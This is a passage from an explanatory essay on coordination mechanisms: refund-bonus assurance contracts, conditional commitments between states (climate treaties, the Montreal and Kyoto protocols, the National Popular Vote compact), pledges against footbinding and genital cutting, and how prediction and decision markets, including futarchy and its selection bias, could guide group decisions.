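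In April and May 2014 the team tested the idea by mailing 2,000 letters asking residents of Jamestown and Aquidneck Island, Rhode Island, to help protect a ten-acre field. Some letters asked for $40 or $60 and promised only a refund if the drive failed. Others also promised a payment of $20 or $40 in that case to people who gave at least the requested amount. About 1,500 letters arrived, and 66 people gave a total of $4,377.

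The payments made no significant difference to whether people gave. With five versions of the letter and an average of 13 donors per version, the pilot was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Some residents told the team they found the offer unexpected. Liu and colleagues suggest presenting it as a patron's thank-you for helping with the attempt, since people may wonder why a charity would pay them for its own failure.

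Real campaigns with refund bonuses appear to be very rare. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, an online essay in favour of them, says that "no one is using them". The Rhode Island pilot offered refund bonuses to real donors, but it is too small to settle whether the laboratory gains would carry over to real campaigns.

### Who pays the bonus

An organiser who promises each signer $100 if a drive for 500 signatures fails would owe $49,900 if 499 people signed. A small group of scholars couldn't risk this. Li and colleagues propose that a patron could provide the money, much as donors now offer matching grants, or that a government could provide it as a subsidy. Paying only early signers would also cap the amount owed.

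Requiring everyone's signature makes signing the dominant strategy in theory, but the patron has to pay if even one person refuses out of stubbornness or principle. It also gives opponents an easy way to make the drive fail. A publisher that wanted to stop scholars leaving its journals would need to persuade only one of them not to sign, and the patron would then owe all the others a bonus.

An organiser who is one signature short would much rather buy the last signature than pay bonuses to everyone who signed. This is harmless in a fundraising drive, because the organiser's money counts as much as anyone else's. But when people are pledging to act, it gives the organiser a reason to accept a signature from someone who will never follow through.

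On the other hand, the risk of having to pay a bonus can make offering one a sign of quality. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), 168 students took turns as inventors and investors. Good projects paid investors well, and bad ones lost their money. Inventors always knew whether their project was good, but each investor had only a 25% chance of being warned about a bad one. Inventors offered a bonus on 70% of good projects but only 31% of bad ones. Good projects were funded 46% of the time when inventors chose whether to offer a bonus, compared with 17.5% when a computer assigned bonuses at random. Bad projects did about equally poorly in both cases.

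### People who sign for the bonus

A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* worried that people who don't care about a project would pledge in the hope of a bonus, and might even try to sabotage the drive. In Tabarrok's model, this becomes a serious problem when the price is above what people think the project is worth. The stable outcome is then one signature short of the threshold, which is the most expensive failure for the organiser. Suppose the organiser of the footbridge misjudges its value and asks each neighbour for 65. One neighbour signs and collects 5 when the drive fails. The other won't sign, because that would complete the drive and leave both of them paying 65 for a bridge worth 60.

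In a fundraising drive, the risk of having to pay if the drive succeeds deters some people who would sign only for the bonus. A pledge to act lacks this deterrent unless signers put down a deposit. A scholar with no intention of leaving the old journals could sign, collect the bonus if the drive failed and break the promise if it succeeded. Besides costing the organiser money, such signatures would make the drive look stronger than it was and could trigger the pledge, leaving sincere signers to move almost alone.

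Another reason the scheme suits pledges of restraint badly is that the bonus gives signers no reason to keep their word after the drive closes. An organiser can check on the agreed date that a bridge is standing, but scholars who promise to stop sending articles to costly journals have to keep that promise year after year. The organiser can also get a price for a bridge, but doesn't know what each signer is giving up, so a bonus that delights a tenured professor may mean little to a postdoctoral researcher whose next job depends on a famous journal.

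The Rhode Island drive asked donors only for money, but that money was meant to buy a form of restraint, since the farmer would have to leave the hay standing. The restraint was limited to one field and one nesting season, and anyone driving past could see whether the farmer had mown.

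## Conditional commitments between states and within communities

In a conditional commitment, each party states how much it will do depending on what the others do. A country might promise to cut its fishing catch by 10% if its neighbours cut theirs by 10%, and by 30% if they cut theirs by 30%. The organiser of a pledge drive, by contrast, usually offers everyone the same terms. The neuroscientists who each chose their own threshold for sharing code made a simple conditional commitment, though they could choose only when to act and not how much to do. The freedom to choose both suits states, which differ greatly in size and costs and have no organiser above them to set a threshold.

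### Why the promise has to bind

Two countries share a polluted lake and face the same payoffs as in the journal prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 10 if both clean up and 6 if neither does. If only one cleans up, it gets 0 and the other gets 12. Without promises, both keep polluting, because each does better by polluting whether the other cleans up (12 instead of 10) or not (6 instead of 0).

Now suppose each country gives a neutral agency an instruction that the agency can enforce. The first country's payoffs are:

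| First country's instruction | Second refuses | Second will clean up if the first does | Second will clean up regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Clean up if the other does | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean up regardless | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two conditional promises are consistent with both countries cleaning up and with neither doing so, so the agency needs a rule that picks the more ambitious outcome. Each country then gets 10, and one that switched to refusing would get 6, so cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium too, but a country has little reason to refuse. Promising to clean up regardless is never better than the conditional promise and sometimes much worse, so neither country should expect the other to do it. With that option ruled out, the conditional promise is always at least as good as refusing.

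The promises achieve nothing if the agency can only read them aloud. Like the scholars' pledge, they carry no penalty, so each side is still better off polluting, whatever its neighbour does. Both will pollute unless breaking a promise damages their reputation or harms them in some other way. AI companies that make conditional statements about slowing down face the same temptation to break them.

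### Choosing one's own number

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) extends the idea to larger groups. Each member chooses a minimum number of contributors and offers to contribute if that number is met. The mechanism then picks the largest set of contributors that satisfies everyone's conditions.

An earlier working paper, Reischmann's *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), describes the first experiment, with 195 participants in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every player had 10 points to keep or invest, and each investment gave each of the five players 6 points. An investor therefore lost 4 points while the group gained 20. In some groups players chose whether to invest, while in the others they could offer to invest only if at least *k* others did, and a computer enforced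 the result.

Suppose three of five players will each invest if two others do, and the remaining two refuse. The investors get 18 points each and the refusers 28. A refuser can safely switch to "only if all four others do", since that offer takes effect only if everyone invests, which gives each player 30. If both refusers switch, everyone invests. The process can also stop with one free rider, when four players invest and each requires three others to do so. The free rider gets 34 points and has no reason to join, and none of the four can leave without ending the deal and falling from 24 points to 10.

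In the last ten rounds, players who could make conditional offers invested 93% of the time, compared with 60% for players who couldn't. The two rates had started out similar. In a harder version, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, and players knew whether this applied to them but not whether it applied to anyone else. Among those who stood to gain, the rates were 81% with conditional offers and 53% without.

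Conditional deals could also collapse suddenly. Near the end of the harder version, some players tried to free-ride, which broke the others' conditions and ended contributions from the whole group. The theory was better at predicting where groups would settle than how they would get there. It assumes that players make only offers that can't leave them worse off, but about half or more of the offers could have done so.

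### A common carbon price

In 2015 David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed a simpler conditional commitment for climate policy, in an article reprinted in *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017). They illustrate it with a game in which ten players have $10 each. Players pledge money to a pot, and a referee doubles the pot and divides it equally among them, so each dollar returns 20 cents to the player who gave it. If each player pays what they pledged, a selfish player pledges nothing.

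The referee then changes one rule, so that everyone pays only the lowest amount anyone has pledged. If the lowest pledge is *m* dollars, each player pays *m*, receives 2*m* and ends with 10 + *m*. Pledging the full $10 can't hurt a player, and it helps whenever their pledge would otherwise be the lowest. Selfish players should therefore all pledge $10 and end with $20.

This works because all ten players gain equally. A player who got nothing from the pot would pledge $0 and keep the other nine at $0 too. Countries differ in this way, and their differences made it hard to find a common commitment at the 1997 Kyoto climate talks. Cramton and colleagues say that negotiators suggested at least ten formulas for national emission limits and agreed on none. Equal percentage cuts would have been hard on growing economies, while equal permits per person would have required rich countries to pay poor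 ones huge sums. In the end, countries named their own targets, which ranged from an 8% cut to a 10% increase on 1990 levels.

The four instead proposed a common minimum price on carbon emissions. Each country could reach it through taxes or tradable permits and would keep the revenue. Countries would set the price by a large majority vote, so the least willing country could not decide it, and the result would be "a coalition of the willing". Rich members would also pay into a fund for poor ones, and the payments would rise with the agreed price to give poor countries a reason to vote for a high one.

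Ian Parry objects in the same book that countries can make a good start without waiting for one another. Pricing carbon reduces coal burning and therefore deaths from local air pollution. Parry argues that for many countries these domestic benefits easily outweigh the costs of a significant carbon price. If so, a country that makes all of its effort conditional is delaying something it ought to do anyway. The same would have been true of the researchers who already preregistered their studies, had they made doing so conditional. The country would do better to adopt the carbon price that its domestic benefits justify and make only further increases conditional.

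### Laws that refer to one another

Countries could also make conditional commitments without agreeing on a common price or even meeting. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating what it will do if other countries' laws commit those countries to do enough.

In one example, country A passes a law offering one gigatonne of carbon cuts for every two made worldwide, up to 10 gigatonnes a year. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law offering 8 gigatonnes if the world total reaches 30. The calculation of what each country owes starts with the highest offers and removes any whose conditions fail, repeating until nothing changes. The highest offers add up to 34 gigatonnes, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect at once.

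If D repeals its law, the total falls to 26. B and C are then no longer bound, which leaves A with nobody to match, so the one repeal cancels 34 gigatonnes of cuts. Heitzig and colleagues recommend offers that shrink gradually as others do less. A country in recession could then reduce its own offer, and the others' obligations would adjust without new legislation.

The team tested the scheme on simulated countries that learned by trial and error. In a simple model, the countries did significantly better than without negotiations but did not reach the best equilibrium. Results from a more detailed model of climate and trade were inconclusive. The simulations assumed that every country obeyed its own law. The proposal relies partly on citizens and courts to enforce these laws, but they can do little if a parliament repeals them.

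### When nobody knows how much is enough

A group may not need binding promises if doing too little would bring disaster on all its members. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a one-round game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, players announced non-binding pledges.

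With the threshold known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the experimenters made the threshold uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss. The other four faced a risk of at least 80%, and they all suffered the loss too.

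The collapse occurs because uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold of 150, a player's fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6 and return €0.75 to the buyer. The net cost of €5.25 is well below the €15 at stake, so buying a fair share pays if the others do the same. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the usual €0.05 return makes the chip worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group, but it costs the buyer €1.

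An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips (€15 divided by the chip's net cost of €0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students, with 10 groups for each range:

| Possible threshold | What happened | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
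|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 groups removed the risk entirely, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance of escape | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Every group suffered the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Every group suffered the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group reduced its risk by 7 percentage points, the rest not at all | 18% |

The last column bears directly on conditional promises. The pledges were not binding in any version. Players mostly kept them when doing so was in their own interest and mostly broke them when the threshold was very uncertain.

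Real negotiations last for years, and scientists may learn more in that time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) simulated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. At first, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132, which increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not have this effect. Climate scientists are unlikely to locate a tipping point so precisely, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need some other way to deter free riders.

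### Treaties that wait for members

Treaties often take effect only after enough states have ratified them, which makes them assurance contracts between states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications from parties responsible for two-thirds of the estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. It met these conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

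The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect. According to United Nations records, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A condition based on emissions stops a treaty from binding only small polluters, but it can also give a large polluter a veto. The United States, with 36% of the emissions, withdrew its support in 2001. Russia had another 17%, so the remaining countries could not reach 55% without it. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* calls Russian ratification "vital" from that point. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the treaty took effect the following February.

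Reaching the threshold did not make membership attractive. The United States stayed out and still benefited from any cuts the members made. Cramton and colleagues say that Japan, Russia, Canada and New Zealand left after a review of the treaty's first phase in 2012.

Montreal's members also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Suppose such restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 3 in the lake example. If the other country joins, staying out is then worth 9 instead of 12, while joining is worth 10. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A country would still need to be about 86% sure of the other before cleaning up, because a lone mover gets 0. The entry-into-force clause protects against that risk, since neither country has to do anything until both have joined. With both the clause and the trade restrictions, joining is at least as good as staying out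 whatever the other country does. Trade restrictions also penalize countries that refuse to join, unlike the penalty for breaking a pledge in the journal example, which could not reach scholars who refused to sign.

Barrett and Dannenberg credit trade restrictions with enforcing the Montreal Protocol's limits. Those restrictions probably don't account for the whole difference between Montreal and the Kyoto Protocol. Montreal covered a small group of industrial chemicals, while Kyoto's targets affected nearly every use of coal, oil and gas.

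American states are using a similar clause to change how the country elects its president. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electoral votes to whichever candidate wins the most votes nationwide, once the members hold at least 270. A state that did this alone might give its votes to a candidate its own residents had rejected, without ensuring that the national winner became president. The threshold removes that risk because 270 is a majority of the 538 electoral votes, so the members could decide the election whatever the other states did.

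Virginia joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in April 2026, bringing the total to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, according to Michigan Public's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026). As of June, the compact still needed 48 more votes to take effect. National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* cites an analyst who thinks they could come in 2027 from Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 61. The compact governs an election only if it is in effect on 20 July of the election year.

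All the members so far have Democratic leaders, as Time (2026) notes, and opponents are likely to challenge the compact in court if it reaches 270 electoral votes. The clause reassures states that want a national popular vote, but it gives states that prefer the present system no reason to join.

### The pledges against footbinding

Families have also used conditional commitments. For centuries, many Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet, because a girl with natural feet was unlikely to find a husband. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that this was a convention no family could safely abandon alone. Reformers formed associations of parents who promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. They also ran education campaigns and publicised foreign disapproval.

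In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) describe a simple model of genital cutting. The same logic helps to explain why such a pledge might work. Suppose a successful marriage is worth 10 to a family and the harm of binding subtracts 4. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. If every family binds, each gets 6. A family that stops alone gets 0, but if all families stop, each gets 10.

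When a share *x* of families bind, binding is worth 10*x* − 4 on average and stopping is worth 10(1 − *x*). Stopping becomes better once *x* falls below 70%, so reformers need just over 30% of families to stop together. The rest should then follow in their own interest.

The promise about sons matters as much as the one about daughters. If parents promised only not to bind their daughters' feet, the girls would still have to find husbands among families who wanted brides with bound feet. The promise about sons provides potential husbands for them. If members can arrange marriages within the association, even a group well below 30% can gain by ending the practice.

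The change could be very fast. Big Think's *How to Change Society* repeats Mackie's example of a large group of families in the countryside south of Beijing, in which 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none of those born after 1919 did. One would expect such speed if families were waiting for each other. But it can't show how much the pledges contributed, because the other campaigns and a revolution took place in the same years.

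Mackie proposed using the same methods against female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The practice has no known health benefits and can cause lifelong harm or death. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning in Malicounda, had come up with the pledge without having heard of the theory, and that it was spreading to nearby villages. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars on programmes that work towards a public declaration, at which families announce together that they will stop.

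### Cutting rates in 45 Sudanese communities

If cutting is a convention like the one in the model, nearly all the families in a community would cut their daughters or nearly none would. Efferson and colleagues tested this in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013. Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the researchers looked for physical evidence. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The study covered about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities. Photographers took pictures of their feet, and doctors asked them about cutting during a routine medical exam.

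One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100%. The others were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that did not. Families who cut often lived next door to families who did not.

A community might still contain two separate marriage markets, each with its own convention. The researchers therefore surveyed 2,458 adults. In every community, some said their family would refuse a marriage over the other family's cutting practice, and others said it would not. The team extended the model to allow for such differences and for separate markets, but the extended model still had no stable mixture within a community. A test of 2,260 adults' unconscious attitudes also found a single cluster of scores, whereas two opposing conventions should have produced two clusters.

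The data come from a single season in one Sudanese state. Some communities might have been partway through a change at the time, though it would be odd if nearly all 45 were. Efferson and colleagues accept that marriage prospects matter to some families, but they reject the idea that whole communities are stuck with cutting because each family is waiting for the others to stop. They did not test any programme, as Efferson told the journalist Dewedar, so the results do not show that the Senegalese pledges failed.

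They do give a reason to doubt how much a successful declaration achieves. Sonja Vogt, quoted by the University of Zurich, warns that a declaration may attract only families already inclined to stop cutting and have little effect on the rest, who have "important private reasons" for it. Suppose 40% of families in a village would continue even if everyone else stopped. A pledge could relieve the other 60% of worry about their daughters' marriage prospects, and some of them may need that assurance to stop, but it would not change what the 40% do.

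## How prediction markets and decision markets would guide a group

Before asking people to sign a pledge, an organiser has to guess whether the new arrangement would be better and how many people would switch to it. Prediction markets pay people who answer such questions accurately.

### From price to probability

Suppose traders can buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if most authors in a field have moved to a cheap new journal by the end of 2030, and nothing if they haven't. A trader who puts the chance at 40% should value the contract at 40 cents. If it sells for 30 cents, that trader expects to gain an average of 10 cents by buying it, and heavy buying raises the price. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would sell. If the price settles at 35 cents, the market's forecast is about 35%.

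This is only a rough probability, because traders may dislike risk or have better uses for their money until 2030. Large bets also move the price more than small ones. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, counts this as a strength, because it gives the most influence to people who are confident enough to bet and haven't already lost their money on bad bets.

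A price could help a stuck group by showing which alternative is better, though that takes a slightly more complicated market. It could also show everyone at the same time that their colleagues will probably move. In the journal assurance game, a scholar moves only if the others are at least 60% likely to move. A widely reported price of 80 cents would meet that condition, and each scholar would know that colleagues had seen it too.

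But the price then affects the event it forecasts. If all the scholars treat the price as the chance that the others will move, they will all move if it is above 60 cents, and traders who foresee this will bid the contract up towards $1. If the price is below 60 cents, they will all stay and the contract will become worthless. Either forecast would come true, so the market can settle on the same bad equilibrium as the scholars. A rich supporter of the move could try to push the price above 60 cents by buying contracts, and would make a profit if the scholars followed. A publisher could try to push it down by selling them.

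### Two markets for one decision

A decision market forecasts an outcome under each option. Suppose the board of a learned society must either adopt the new journal or keep the old one. It first chooses a measurable goal, such as the average number of readers per article in 2030. It then opens two markets in contracts that pay $1 for every 100 readers. Trades in one market stand only if the board adopts the new journal, and trades in the other stand only if it keeps the old one.

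The board also announces that it will adopt the new journal if that journal's contract trades at least 20 cents higher, on average, over the final week. The prices are $6.20 for the new journal and $5.40 for the old, which are forecasts of 620 and 540 readers per article, so the board adopts the new journal and refunds every trade in the other market. In 2030 an auditor counts 580 readers per article, so each contract pays $5.80, and anyone who bought at $6.20 loses 40 cents. Nobody finds out how many readers the old journal would have had.

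Because of the refund, someone trading the new journal's contract needs to think only about futures in which the board adopts the journal. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, get the same result without refunds. His example is whether moving troops would lead to war. For $1, a trader buys two notes, one paying $1 if the troops move and the other paying $1 if they don't. Traders can then exchange "move" notes for notes that pay $1 only if the troops move and war follows. If 100 of these war notes trade for 15 "move" notes, the forecast is a 15% chance of war if the troops move.

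### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that would use decision markets to choose a country's laws. Voters would still decide what the country wants. Their elected representatives would turn those wishes into a formula for national welfare, and agencies would later measure that welfare. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect the measurement. A policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise expected welfare.

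The proposal assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets gather it better than any other known institution, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well. Hanson cites a finding that only 29% of American adults could name their member of Congress. He also argues that policy on subjects such as tariffs and immigration tends to follow public opinion even where the relevant experts disagree. Governments consult academics, but often to justify what they have already decided.

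Hanson explains in his short manifesto *Futarchy* that putting experts in charge would not solve this. Once in power, they might serve their own interests, and they would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market needs no official list of experts, since anyone can bet and people who are often wrong lose money.

Hanson supports the view that information is the main problem by arguing that nations would adopt far fewer bad policies "if it were common knowledge that such policies were bad". His argument is less convincing for a group in an inadequate equilibrium. For example, scholars complain publicly about journal prices but keep submitting articles. But the argument does fit some of Yudkowsky's cases. People who knew that a feeding formula was harming newborns had no credible way to convince hospitals, and a market forecasting deaths under each formula would have given them one.

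### A harmful programme with a high price

Suppose national output is 100 in good times and 80 in bad times, each equally likely, and a proposed programme would lower it by 2 in either case.

| | Good times | Bad times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the programme** | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| **With the programme** | 98 | 78 | 88 |

Officials know which state the economy is in. Traders don't, but they know that officials will adopt the programme only in good times. A contract that stands only if officials adopt the programme is therefore worth 98, and one that stands only if they don't is worth 80. Both prices are correct forecasts, but anyone who treats the difference between them as the programme's effect will conclude that it adds 18.

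The bias can mislead even when the officials' habits are less extreme. If they adopt the programme in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, the prices are 90 with it and 88 without it, while the true averages are 88 with it and 90 without it. The bias can also make a useful policy look bad. If officials use a rescue package only in bad times, and it adds 5 to output, the prices are 85 with the package and 100 without it.

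In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Its forecast was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It put the chance of the pause passing at only 1.5%. Its reasoning was that Congress would act so suddenly only after a severe shock, which would also make the damage more likely. A policymaker could easily misread these figures as evidence that a pause is dangerous.

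### The argument over futarchy's flaw

A conditional price is an estimate of P(A|B), the chance of A given that B happens, but a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and healthier in other ways, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 under the name decision selection bias. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, presented it as a general objection to futarchy, and Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argued that it makes the whole idea faulty.

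One answer is for the government to follow the prices, so that officials' private knowledge no longer affects the decision. If it does this in the output example, and traders know nothing about the state of the economy, the contracts should trade at 88 and 90, and the government will reject the programme.

Dynomight replies with an example involving two coins. An organiser will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, and that contract pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may still pay more for B, because someone might find out which side it lands on before the market closes. If it is heads, B's price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it is tails, B's price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and anyone who bought B will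 get a refund.

Even a small chance of discovery is enough to make a contract on B worth more than one on A. Suppose the chance is 10%, and the organiser flips B if nobody discovers anything. The organiser then flips B 95.9% of the time, and B lands heads in 59% of all cases. A contract on B is therefore worth 59/95.9, or about 61.5 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. When Bolton Bailey turned the thought experiment into a real market, traders priced B far above A before B's nature became known.

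In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the arithmetic but argues that the bias appears only when new information arrives after traders set prices and someone then uses it to decide. A decision-maker can avoid the bias by letting insiders trade and by announcing the decision time just beforehand, so that traders don't expect the decision to depend on later news.

Dynomight also described a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser closes the markets and flips a coin, and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the nature of B. The markets are therefore as likely to close before the reveal as after it, which makes B worth about 74 cents. This mispricing can lead the organiser to choose the worse coin. If B had only a 50% chance of being the heads coin, it would still trade at about 67 cents, and an organiser who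 closed the markets before the reveal would flip it instead of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

Hanson would hold a new market before each possible decision, with the options to flip A, flip B or wait. A bet on B would then stand only if the organiser flipped B that day. Traders could no longer count on a later discovery, so the 50% coin would trade at 50 cents.

A commenter on Dynomight's essay objected that nobody would push a worse coin into the lead, because the purchase would cause the organiser to flip it. That is true just before the market closes, but not when the closing date is random. A trader who pushes the 50% coin up to 61 cents still holds a contract worth 67 cents.

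Hanson's remedies suit a board that can choose when to decide. They are harder to apply to a whole discipline, whose members decide one at a time, over several years, while news keeps arriving. A market on a journal's readership "if the field moves" would also have the original bias, because a field is most likely to move to a journal that is already doing well.

### Making some decisions at random

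Both sides agree that random decisions remove the bias. In one of Hanson's versions, a government commits to rolling two dice before deciding. If both show one, which happens 1 time in 36, it flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders can place bets that apply only in that case. Since a coin toss gives no information about the economy, the output contracts trade at 88 with the programme and 90 without it.

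The government can then use those prices in the other 35 cases. But it must sometimes adopt a policy that it expects to do harm. A bet also stands only if the dice show two ones and the coin picks the policy it is about, so traders will nearly always get a refund, and someone who buys a contract priced $1 too low gains only 1.4 cents on average.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less wasteful method, rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise accept. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change. The output example suggests that traders would need a separate market for the random rejections. If officials who adopt the programme only in good times cancel it at random 5% of the time, the ordinary price without the programme rises only from 80 to about 81, because most of the cases without it are still in bad times. A separate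 contract covering only the random cancellations would trade at 100, above the price of 98 with the programme, which would show that the programme does harm.

### Paying experts to tell the truth

Refunds can also reward lying, even when traders and officials have the same information about the economy. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. In the current forecasts, solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The company will pick whichever option has the better final forecast, and it pays experts for improving the forecast of the option it picks.

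An honest expert would lower the solar forecast to one third. The company would then choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. The expert earns more by also claiming, falsely, that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, and under the scoring formula in the example, the expert earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company has a one-third chance of profit instead of the 40% chance it would have had with wind.

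Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring formula can make honesty the best policy for every expert. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extends this result by showing that honest forecasts are always an expert's best choice only if every option has some chance of being picked and the payment for an option grows as its chance shrinks.

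Suppose the company picks the option with the worse forecast 1% of the time and multiplies the payment by 100 when it does. An honest expert now earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast, even though the company usually picks wind. Lying about wind would cost the expert 0.32 on average, more than the gain from solar. But the company has to be able to make the larger payment. If it cuts the 1% to 0.1%, it makes fewer bad choices but has to multiply the payment by 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of picking the option with the worse forecast approaches zero.

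Their guarantee covers each forecast separately, so an expert who trades more than once may still mislead others to profit by correcting them later. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that under certain conditions a decision-maker can avoid randomising if experts report simultaneously, without seeing each other's forecasts, because none can be sure which option will win. A decision-maker can also ask a single expert to recommend an option, but this gives up the advantage of gathering knowledge from many people.

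### Manipulation, thin trading and the choice of goal

A publisher that wanted the learned society to keep its old journal could buy the old journal's contracts at inflated prices, but it would lose money when they paid out. It would do better to sell the new journal's contracts until their price fell. If this worked, the board would keep the old journal and refund all trades in the new journal's contracts, so the publisher would lose only the temporary use of its money.

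Hanson argues that attempts to manipulate prices need not bias them overall, because anyone who corrects a distorted price can profit. In a decision market, though, people who buy the underpriced contracts profit only if the board adopts the new journal. If each of them expects too few others to buy, they have little reason to tie up their money, so correcting the price is itself a small coordination problem.

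*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a field experiment on several hundred ordinary prediction markets, in which the effects of manipulation could last a long time, especially where there was little trading. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post about organisations that use their own token's price as the goal, describes how people can design proposals that raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value. It concludes that such a system needs human reviewers.

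Hanson invented the market scoring rule for markets with little trading. A sponsor pays traders according to how much they improve the current forecast, so a trader doesn't need to find someone to take the other side of the bet. In one version, a trader who moves a forecast from 50% to 80% gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% would expect to profit from this trade, but someone who thinks it is still 50% would not. The sponsor can lose at most $69 on the question, however many people trade.

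Distant outcomes make the problem worse. If money elsewhere earns 4% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today. Paying interest on the money in the market removes this discount. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants put 16.9% of their wealth into long-term markets without interest, compared with 74.9% in short-term markets. But prices were much less distorted than theory predicted.

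A decision market also promotes only the outcomes its sponsor measures. A futarchy that judged policies by GDP alone could approve one that raised output but ruined people's health. Hanson would let elected representatives add health, leisure, happiness, inequality and the environment to the measure of welfare. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* also calls for the agencies that measure welfare to be independent enough to resist pressure, and for courts that can strike down improper changes to its definition.

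This gives people a place to argue about values, but they can still game the measure. If the learned society counted readers, authors could ask their students to open every article. The goal must also account for the problem the group wants to escape, because a market in readership alone would ignore the prices libraries pay.

### A forecast without a decision-maker

The learned society can follow its market because its board has the power to choose an official journal. Thousands of authors have no such board, so even if a perfect market showed that they would all be better off at the new journal, each author would still risk moving alone. The forecast would help them agree on where to go, but they would still need a pledge, a date or some other reason to expect one another to move.

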